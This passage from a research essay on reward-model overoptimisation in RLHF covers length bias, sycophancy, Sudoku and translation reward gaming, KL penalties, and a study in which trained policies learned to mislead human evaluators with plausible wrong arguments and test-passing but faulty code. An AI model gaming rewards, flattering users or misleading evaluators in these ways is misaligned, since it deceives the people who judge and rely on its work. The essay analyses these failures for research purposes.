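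The starting model would almost never have written this text. It was also unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on, but so was the ordinary fiction that the policy had been writing from the start. A policy trained on the same classifier with a KL penalty wrote fluent English that sometimes sounded like a customer review. In one scene, a woman named Ailia rises to face a man named Gunnar, and in the continuation someone exclaims, "I love this whole room."

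Labellers compared this policy with one whose reward model was trained on 5,000 human choices between story continuations. They preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the passages. Part of this gap may arise because the stories differ from the first reward model's training data, as in the Welsh example, but part may also arise because a positive review is not quite the same as a happy story.

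The overtrained summaries from Stiennon and colleagues also contain broken language, but they follow a template. Eight of the published examples contain "???", then "negatively effecting", then some version of "thoghtwise". Six of the eight mention a failed attempt at compromise, which the human-written summaries rarely do. Some also get the story wrong. In one, a girlfriend snoops through someone else's things, but in the human-written summary she hides her own online activity.

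Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the amount of training through the KL penalty, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Training must therefore have been moving towards text that people disliked and the reward model overrated, because a reward model that had only become uninformative would have shown no correlation. Since people judged the summaries, rather than a simulated judge, this is some of the best evidence for the fourth claim, that the resulting text is worse.

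Other failures occur in fluent text. The main summarisation models that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news. The researchers thought less highly of the summaries than the labellers did. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

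Neither sense of "out-of-distribution" fits this case well. The researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's own summaries and refitting the reward model, so the reward model's training data included copied sentences. The starting model also copied sometimes, and about 10% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, compared with 78% after training. Whether the text got worse depends on who judges it and which quality they judge. On accuracy, the copied news summaries did better, with 29 of 30 accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained by imitation.

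The apologies that Huang and colleagues reported may also have begun as familiar text and become unusual only as they multiplied. In a related test, they manually sorted a policy's responses to 100 prompts into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, then compared how the language model Llama 3 8B represented them internally. Average similarity was 0.75 between normal responses, 0.67 between exploitative ones, and 0.45 between a normal response and an exploitative one. The exploitative responses were therefore distinctive, but the test did not compare them with the reward model's training data.

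Fluent text can fail in other ways too. Gao and colleagues mention policies that gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Lambert lists language switching and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Language switching is more likely to be unusual in both senses when the prompt and the training comparisons are in English.

Repetition is harder to classify as in or out of distribution. A loop may start with an unlikely phrase, but after a few rounds a language model gives a high probability to further repetition. If the starting model gives the opening a probability of one in a million and each of the next 100 tokens a probability of 95%, the loop's total probability is about one in 170 million. An ordinary 100-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 50% would have a total probability of about one in $10^{30}$.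 The loop is far more probable than any single ordinary answer, but labellers would hardly ever see it because there are so many ordinary answers.

Language models give high probability to some useless text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes a search for a language model's most probable output. When the search excluded empty outputs, the result for LLaMA-7B was "\end{code}" 17.2% of the time. Outputs that repeat strings from the prompt are also highly probable. A KL penalty may therefore only weakly discourage some kinds of repetition, even when the comparisons contained no repetitive text and the reward model's scores for it are guesses.

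### How far training moves the policy

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so figures from different runs are easier to compare per token. The first two rows below come from Ziegler and colleagues, who chose the KL divergence in advance, and the last from Stiennon and colleagues:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum length (tokens) | Nats per token | Labellers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
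| Descriptive story continuations | 6 | 24 | 0.25 | Preferred to the starting model's, 86% to 14% |
| Positive story continuations | 10 | 24 | 0.42 | Preferred to the starting model's, 88% to 12% |
| Overtrained Reddit summaries | 250 | 48 | At least 5.2 | Worse than human-written summaries |

At 0.42 nats per token, the policy gives its tokens, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability that the starting model does. At 5.2 nats per token, the factor is about 180. The successful policies had moved far enough from the starting model for people to notice a clear change in style, but not nearly far enough for the language to break down.

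Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This may be because, for small changes to a network, the KL divergence is approximately a quadratic function of the change in its parameters. If successive updates push in the same direction, the total change is proportional to the number of steps, so the KL divergence grows with the square of that number. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the KL divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

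The quadratic rule implies that a run with a KL divergence of 10 nats would reach 250 nats after five times as many steps. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which under this rule increases roughly in proportion to training time. The rate differs between models, though, and their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

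Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model. They therefore adjusted $\beta$ during some runs, raising it in steps of up to 2% when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low.

A policy that moves further from its starting model does not necessarily produce worse text. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B against a frozen reward model and against one that they updated during training. The policy trained with the updated reward model moved further from its starting model, but it won 38.2% of comparisons on a chat benchmark scored by an automatic judge, compared with 30.2% for the policy trained with the frozen one.

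Stiennon and colleagues tested more directly whether text is worse when it is improbable under the supervised model that training started from. They took pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback and checked whether labellers preferred the one to which the supervised model gave the higher probability. Labellers preferred that summary no more than half the time, whereas they agreed with the reward model on 62% of the pairs. None of these policies was the overtrained one, so the result does not apply to the gymnastics summary. But for text from successful policies, a summary's probability under the supervised model did not help predict its quality.

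### Comparisons token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured where in a response a chat model differs from the original pretrained model, which a KL figure does not show. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's choice.

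Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Of the tokens the chat version produced, 77.7% were also the pretrained model's first choice, and another 14.5% were its second or third choice. The remaining 7.8%, which they call "shifted", were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the first part of "apologise". Words that stated the facts of an answer usually matched, and the two models differed most in the first few tokens.

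This comparison measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because its baseline is the pretrained model rather than the model from which RLHF began. Two other chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning showed similarly few shifted tokens, so the method cannot isolate the reward model's contribution.

The KL divergence can also be large when agreement is high. Suppose a 100-token answer has eight shifted tokens, and the chat model gave each a probability of 100% while the pretrained model gave it 1%. Those eight tokens add about 37 nats to the divergence. If the pretrained model would rarely produce an answer's opening but continues from it exactly as the chat model does, every later token still counts as a match.

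*Nudging* (2024) also compared pretrained Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo models with their chat versions, and found that the two versions disagree mostly where the pretrained model is unsure. The pretrained model gave its first choice less than a 50% chance at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the two versions disagreed. Much of the change therefore comes from settling choices that the pretrained model had left open, rather than from introducing text it would never write.

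*The Imitation Game* (2026) separates supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. It applies the same ranking test on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks to models trained by imitation and to models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another:

| Training method | First choice of the original model | Second or third choice | Shifted |
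|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Lambert describes a related finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026). Among policies that perform well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones closer to the starting model in KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning does. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, so it can make a good response more probable only after the policy has generated it, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text from any source.

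These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model produce out-of-distribution text. But they are only indirect evidence about RLHF, because tasks such as mathematics usually have checkable answers. A checker gives a correct answer full marks, so a policy that always answers correctly can't increase its reward by changing further. A learned reward model usually has no such limit. Some other text may always score slightly higher, so a policy still being trained to raise its score will keep moving away from the original model, as Gao and colleagues' policies did without a KL penalty.

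### Narrowing and drift

A policy can have a large KL divergence because it writes text that the starting model finds improbable, or because it writes much less varied text than the starting model. The definition of KL divergence splits into two terms that separate these causes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]}_{\text{improbability of the text}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{variety of the text}}.$$

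The first term measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the starting model. The second is the policy's entropy, which is zero if it always writes the same response. The two are equal before training. The KL divergence rises when the first term grows because the policy drifts towards text that the starting model rarely produces, or when the second shrinks because the policy's responses become less varied.

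If every token has a 50% chance, each 48-token summary from the starting model has a probability of one in 280 trillion. The entropy of these summaries and their average negative log-probability are then both 33 nats. A policy that always writes the same one of these summaries has zero entropy, so its KL divergence from the starting model is 33 nats, even though that summary is as probable as any the starting model writes. A policy that keeps the full entropy but writes only summaries that are 280 trillion times less probable under the starting model also has a KL divergence of 33 nats. The reward model may be perfectly accurate on the first policy's summary and useless on everything the second policy writes.

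Narrowing can also add very little KL divergence. A policy that drops half of the starting model's output and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. As Lambert explains, this form of KL divergence penalises a policy for what it writes, so the policy can stop producing whole families of good responses with little penalty.

The split helps to interpret the overtrained summaries. Entropy cannot be negative, so a KL divergence of 250 nats means that the first term was at least 250 nats. The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the supervised model assigned their tokens an average probability of about one in 180, or less. A supervised summariser's own text is almost certainly far more predictable than that. The summaries had become repetitive, but narrowing onto ordinary text could not have produced such a large divergence, so the policy had also drifted far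 from ordinary text.

Preserving variety does not prevent drift. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that had a target of 30 nats. The policy still wrote gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly", and the classifier rated the text as almost certainly positive.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how an ordinary RLHF training run narrowed the range of a model's output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted the distinct word sequences in each set of 16 and used a separate network to measure how similar the summaries were in meaning. On both measures, the RLHF policy's summaries of a post were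 much less varied than the supervised model's. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, though the change was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues describe this as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model tends towards one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 sampling with a learned reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures, so something about the reinforcement learning, beyond the use of a reward model, must have contributed to the loss. In a separate test on general instructions, the team found no meaningful differences in variety, but the answers were longer than the short texts their measures suit.

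In the experiment, a stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post even further and lowered their quality. The penalty rewards a policy both for entropy and for writing text that is probable under the starting model. An ideal optimiser would balance the two and return to the starting model, and so to its variety, as $\beta$ grew. If PPO learns to write probable text more readily than it learns to stay varied, a stronger penalty could instead push the policy towards a few high-probability summaries. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that a language model's most probable outputs can be unrepresentative of what it normally writes.

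Despite the loss of variety, GPT-4 still rated the RLHF policy's individual summaries above the supervised model's. A reward model would not detect the loss either, because it scores one response at a time and gives a stock phrase the same score however often it appears across responses. A reader may have no complaint about one summary but find fifty tiresome. Pairwise comparisons, which supply the training data and most of the evaluations, are poorly suited to detecting this decline.

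## Evidence that reward models also err on familiar text

The rival explanation, misspecification, is that reward models already misjudge familiar text and training amplifies the error. If so, the strange text in samples from late in training is a side effect of pushing an overrated trait to extremes.

### Faults planted in the training data

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained reward models on three kinds of faulty data, then trained a policy against each model. Their main task was Sudoku, treated as text. The policy receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, row by row, and writes the rest. Its reward is a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid is valid. The rules of Sudoku determine whether the grid is actually valid, so the experiment needs no simulated judge.

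In one version, the classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier then labelled every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. During reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids soon ended in 7.

In another version, every label was right, but checking the last row was almost enough to tell valid grids from invalid ones in the training set. A valid grid has no repeated digit in its last row, and 99.9% of the invalid training grids had one. The policy learned to write a last row without repeats, and its grids with errors elsewhere earned an average reward of 0.98.

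In the last version, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit.

| Fault in the data | Classifier's accuracy on held-out grids | Average reward in training | Valid grids written |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Misleading shortcut (first 1,500 steps) | 99.9% | 0.96 | About 7% |
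| Gap in coverage | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

For comparison, a model that imitated the grids labelled valid in the first version, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% correctly. To display the failure, Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, so these rates are probably worse than a cautious developer would see. The three runs are hard to tell apart from their results, because a high score on bad output does not show which fault produced it.

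Of the three causes of error, only the gap in coverage requires text that the classifier had never seen. In the false-label case, the classifier had 500 examples of grids ending in 7 and learned to reproduce their false labels. More grids labelled the same way would have reinforced the error. In the shortcut case, the training set included correctly labelled examples of invalid grids with a clean last row, but too few to stop the classifier from relying on a rule that worked well on the rest.

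The kind of grid that the policy exploited was rare in the training set, making up 0.05% of it in both versions (500 in a million, and about 200 in 400,000). After training, the policy wrote little else. These experiments show that overoptimisation can happen on text that is present in the data, but they don't show a reward model failing on text that was common there.

Pang and colleagues found the same faults in ordinary language tasks. They trained a model to translate Chinese into English, rewarding each word based on experts' marks on earlier translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation.

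In another run the favoured word was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the words in the data and was almost always marked correct. The policy wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. The error began on familiar text, where the reward model accurately learned how the experts had marked the word, but the policy then used the word in sentences that were probably unlike any they had marked.

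Gaps in the training data also caused failures. One reward model, which scored whether a summary was faithful to several articles, was trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. Over 90% of the summaries from the policy trained against it had two tokens or fewer. Such short summaries make hardly any claims that could be unfaithful, so the scores were arguably correct but useless as a measure of summary quality.

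### Length

Outside such constructed cases, the best-documented fault is a preference for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this preference through the comparison data, the reward model and the trained policy on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD dialogue in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

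| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The reward models exaggerated the preference for longer answers in their data. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length and score had a correlation of 0.72, which means that length alone accounts for roughly half the variation in scores among answers to the same question. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned. On most comparisons, the models gave the two answers close to even odds throughout training. The longer answer won in most of the few comparisons they predicted confidently,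 and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

The team then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone, up to a target. A simulated judge preferred this policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy's win rate was one point higher than that of the learned-reward policy. Simulated judges may also favour long answers, but that would not fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT.

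Balancing the comparisons so that long and short answers won equally often gave uneven results. On Stack, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model could barely predict preferences (52.6% accuracy), and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length (0.62).

A longer answer may tell the reader more, so none of this proves that the reward models overrated long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones, then had a language model pad the correct ones from about 170 words to about 480. The padding doesn't affect correctness, so a sound reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often with or without it.

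All five reward models tested failed, but in different directions. An older one did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length but often chose the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer models, at or near the top of a current leaderboard, gave padded solutions lower scores and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length and had evidently overcorrected. Across the five models, the correlation between reward and length for answers to the same prompt had an average magnitude of only 0.10, though this was measured on different prompts from those Singhal and colleagues used.

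The crude version of this fault has weakened in good reward models, although *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a continuing link with length. It also cites a finding that length can grow without any learned preference model. In one rubric-based setup, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

Fein and colleagues found other errors on ordinary text. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before each correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one. Such hedges are common in conversation, so unfamiliarity seems unlikely to explain the result.

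### Flattery

Flattery is harder to audit than length because agreeing with a user is often correct. It led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the labellers' choices from those features. The model was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

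Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether labellers preferred a response, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, flattering answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the flattering answer 45% of the time. Each flattering answer was the one a related reward model scored highest among 4,096 samples from a model instructed to flatter, a selection that corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.3 nats. The results are therefore better evidence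 of how the reward model handles strongly optimised text than of its errors on everyday responses.

Results on everyday responses are milder. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claims, and whether those claims deserved it. People preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset labelled in five countries.

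Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. This variation is good evidence that training on some comparison sets produces a preference for flattery, and it gives little support to the idea that people generally like flattery.

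Reward models trained on such comparisons do make this error. For each of a set of questions in which the user states a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to responses from a different model. As $n$ increased, agreement with the false belief became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others, as their theorem predicts.

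This comes close to the ideal test, which is to measure the reward model's error before optimisation and then check whether it predicts the outcome. The team measured this error on responses it had steered with instructions, and no one checked how closely those responses resembled the reward models' training data. But they were fluent answers to factual questions, so their novelty is unlikely to be the main cause of the error.

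Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, and then had the user suggest a wrong one. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, and the top model on the leaderboard did so 31% of the time. Removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation corrected much of its bias on length and hedging. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones, so the two seem to share a mechanism in these models.

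### When human judgement fails too

A reward model that matched people's judgements perfectly would avoid some of these errors but still make others. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward: the reward that reflects what developers truly want, the reward a human evaluator would give, and the reward used in training. The distribution-shift explanation concerns the gap between the last two, while Wen and colleagues studied the gap between human evaluation and the truth.

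The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, a policy wrote programs, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The reading policies were trained against two learned reward models, one built for the task and the other from general chat preferences. The programming policy was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which was meant to imitate how evaluators check code.

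| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, while the correctness of its outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become careless.

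After training, the policies' mistakes were harder to see. Arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves, and the invented evidence in them was more plausible. One program from the trained policy passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's attempt, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Its code was also more tangled, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests.

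A reward that matched the evaluators more closely would not have prevented this. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with their verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between their verdicts and the truth. Since the evaluators approved of the trained policies more often, a reward that matched their verdicts perfectly would also have scored those policies higher. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often, so the training algorithm did not cause the problem.

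This is still a kind of distribution shift, with people in place of the reward model, because the evaluators were less accurate on the trained policy's outputs than on the starting model's. The usual remedy of labelling the new text would fail because the same people would supply the labels. People with more time might do better, since readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The policies were also small, at 7 billion parameters.

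### A problem of measurement or of generalisation

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture for his course on RLHF, Lambert concludes that overoptimisation "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". Unlike an overfitted model, an overoptimised policy also earns high scores on new prompts. Lambert traces the problem to reward-model accuracy, which he calls "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model learns from comparisons that capture only part of what users want.

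The findings of Wen and colleagues fit this description exactly. It is less convincing as a general account, because the policy and the reward model both have to generalise. Lambert is right that the policy's behaviour generalises to new prompts, but the distribution-shift explanation is about whether the reward model stays accurate on new responses.

Lambert himself describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. According to Lambert, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. Both reward models learned from the same labellers, so any fault in the labels should have raised both scores. The gap must come from something that differed between the models, such as the comparisons each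 had seen, which makes it a failure to generalise. The experiment does not measure the faults that the two models shared, which could be larger.

Lambert also says in the lecture that the false gains come from regions of the reward model that do not correspond to real usage, which is close to the distribution-shift explanation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the two explanations as stages of one process. Training a reward model compresses many human aims into a single score and loses some of them. Optimisation then drives the policy towards text where the score extrapolates poorly.

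### A useful preference carried too far

Length shows how one error can belong to both explanations. Suppose that a set of comparisons contains answers of 100 to 250 tokens, spread evenly, with an average of 175. (The answers in WebGPT average 169.) True quality depends on length $L$ and peaks at 300 tokens:

$$V(L)=-0.2\left(\frac{L-300}{100}\right)^2.$$

If labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the longer answer in about 56% of random pairs, much as in WebGPT. Suppose also that the reward model, like the one in the earlier length example, can represent only a straight line. The best-fitting line rises by half a point per 100 tokens. Within the range of the data, its scores are never off by more than 0.08 points, and it ranks every pair of lengths correctly because quality keeps rising from 100 to 250 tokens.

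Now let the starting model write answers whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 175 and a standard deviation of 40. The tilt raises the mean and leaves the spread unchanged:

| Average length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 425 | 19.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
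| 500 | 33.0 | 1.63 | −0.49 |

The preference for length helps at first and continues to help a little beyond the longest answers in the data, but it does harm past 300 tokens. At 500 tokens, the reward model predicts that labellers would choose the new answer over a 175-token one 84% of the time, but they would actually choose it 38% of the time. The gain in true quality is $d(0.28-0.064d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to best-of-$n$ sampling, and here it follows from a single straight line.

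The failure can be attributed to distribution shift, since all the harm occurs at lengths absent from the data. An audit of rankings within the old range would find nothing wrong, but a modest number of comparisons between 400-token and 500-token answers would expose the error. The failure can also be attributed to misspecification, since the reward model had the wrong rule from the beginning. It had learned that longer answers are better, when they are better only up to a point, and more comparisons from the same range would not correct that rule.

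Both descriptions are accurate, and a more flexible reward model would make them even harder to tell apart. It could learn that an extra token adds 0.008 points at a length of 100 tokens but only 0.002 at 250. Whether it then predicted a decline beyond 300 would depend on how the network happened to generalise.

The reward model's preference for length can be wrong even within its training data. Suppose that true quality peaks at 175 tokens, but hurried labellers mistake length for thoroughness and the reward model learns the same line as before. Every increase in average length then lowers quality, including the first, so distribution shift isn't needed to explain the decline. A correlation between reward and length is consistent with both this case and the previous one. To distinguish them, an audit must also establish whether longer answers are better at the lengths the starting model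 writes.

Reward models may learn to favor agreement with the user in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that comparisons in which most of the users' claims are true can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. That rule fails when a user is wrong. Mistaken users are well within the range of ordinary data, unlike the 500-token answers in the example, so developers can look for this error before they train a policy.

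## Experiments that keep the model near familiar text

If a reward model goes wrong only on unfamiliar text, a policy that never writes such text should not get worse, however long it trains. Researchers have restrained policies in several ways, and although they usually wanted to build better models rather than find the cause of the decline, each method also tests this prediction. The results can mislead, because a restraint may prevent the decline merely by slowing training, and one that fails to prevent it may never have kept the policy within familiar text.

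### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty's coefficient, $\beta$. Gold reward levelled off earlier under a heavier penalty. But at any given KL divergence, gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so a developer could have got the same result by stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence.

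The penalised runs earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is expected, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. Gold reward at the same KL divergence was no higher, so all of the extra proxy reward was error.

The result does not show whether gold reward falls because the policy moves away from the starting model or because it is optimised more, since both increase together during a PPO run. Gao and colleagues also warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from its immediate predecessor. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

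Later experiments partly contradict them. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) kept the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety, dropped the part that anchors the policy to the starting model, and trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where training with the full KL penalty worked well, every run without this anchor quickly overoptimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its supervised starting point even at a twentieth of that rate. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a tenth of the rate, but it did about as well without the variety bonus. The anchor therefore helps, although each configuration had only one run and nobody compared the methods at equal KL divergence.

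Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the early-stopping claim more directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and stopped every run early, including the unpenalised ones, according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results against reference answers:

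| Policy size | Starting model | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

If the KL penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, the third and fourth columns would match. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the team searched for the best penalty strength and a run without the penalty has no such setting. The algorithms also differed, because this team made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's built-in limit on how far the model moves per batch never took effect, whereas Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs had that limit throughout.

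The last column shows runs with gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the policy gradient rather than distance from the starting model. This gradient is large when a small change to the policy would change its reward sharply. The rationale is that exploitable errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward model's score, so training should prefer broad, flat regions. These runs had no KL penalty and still gave the best results.

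### Moving away without losing accuracy

The same team also tried resetting the reference. Training starts with a KL penalty towards the starting model, and after a fixed number of steps the current policy replaces the starting model as the reference. In the ideal case, two rounds give

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

which is the solution for a single round with half the penalty. If training found the ideal policy each time, resets would be an elaborate way of lowering $\beta$.

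On Reddit summaries with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a well-tuned fixed penalty. No strength of fixed penalty matched the gold reward that resets reached at the same KL divergence. Gold reward therefore depends on how a policy is kept near its starting point as well as on its KL divergence, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw when they varied only the penalty. Resets made no difference for the largest Qwen model in this test.

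Ackermann and colleagues also measured the reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries, using the gold model's labels. Within each round, the loss fell once the reward had levelled off, so the reward model was becoming more accurate on what the policy wrote, even though resets let the policy keep moving away from the starting model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy simply decays with distance, but it is compatible with a more careful version of the distribution-shift explanation, in which some unfamiliar regions are safe and others are not. The team's theory is of limited help in telling them apart, because it treats responses as points in a continuous space and does not rule out broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong. A steady preference for longer answers might well be an example of such a region.

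### Distance from the wrong place

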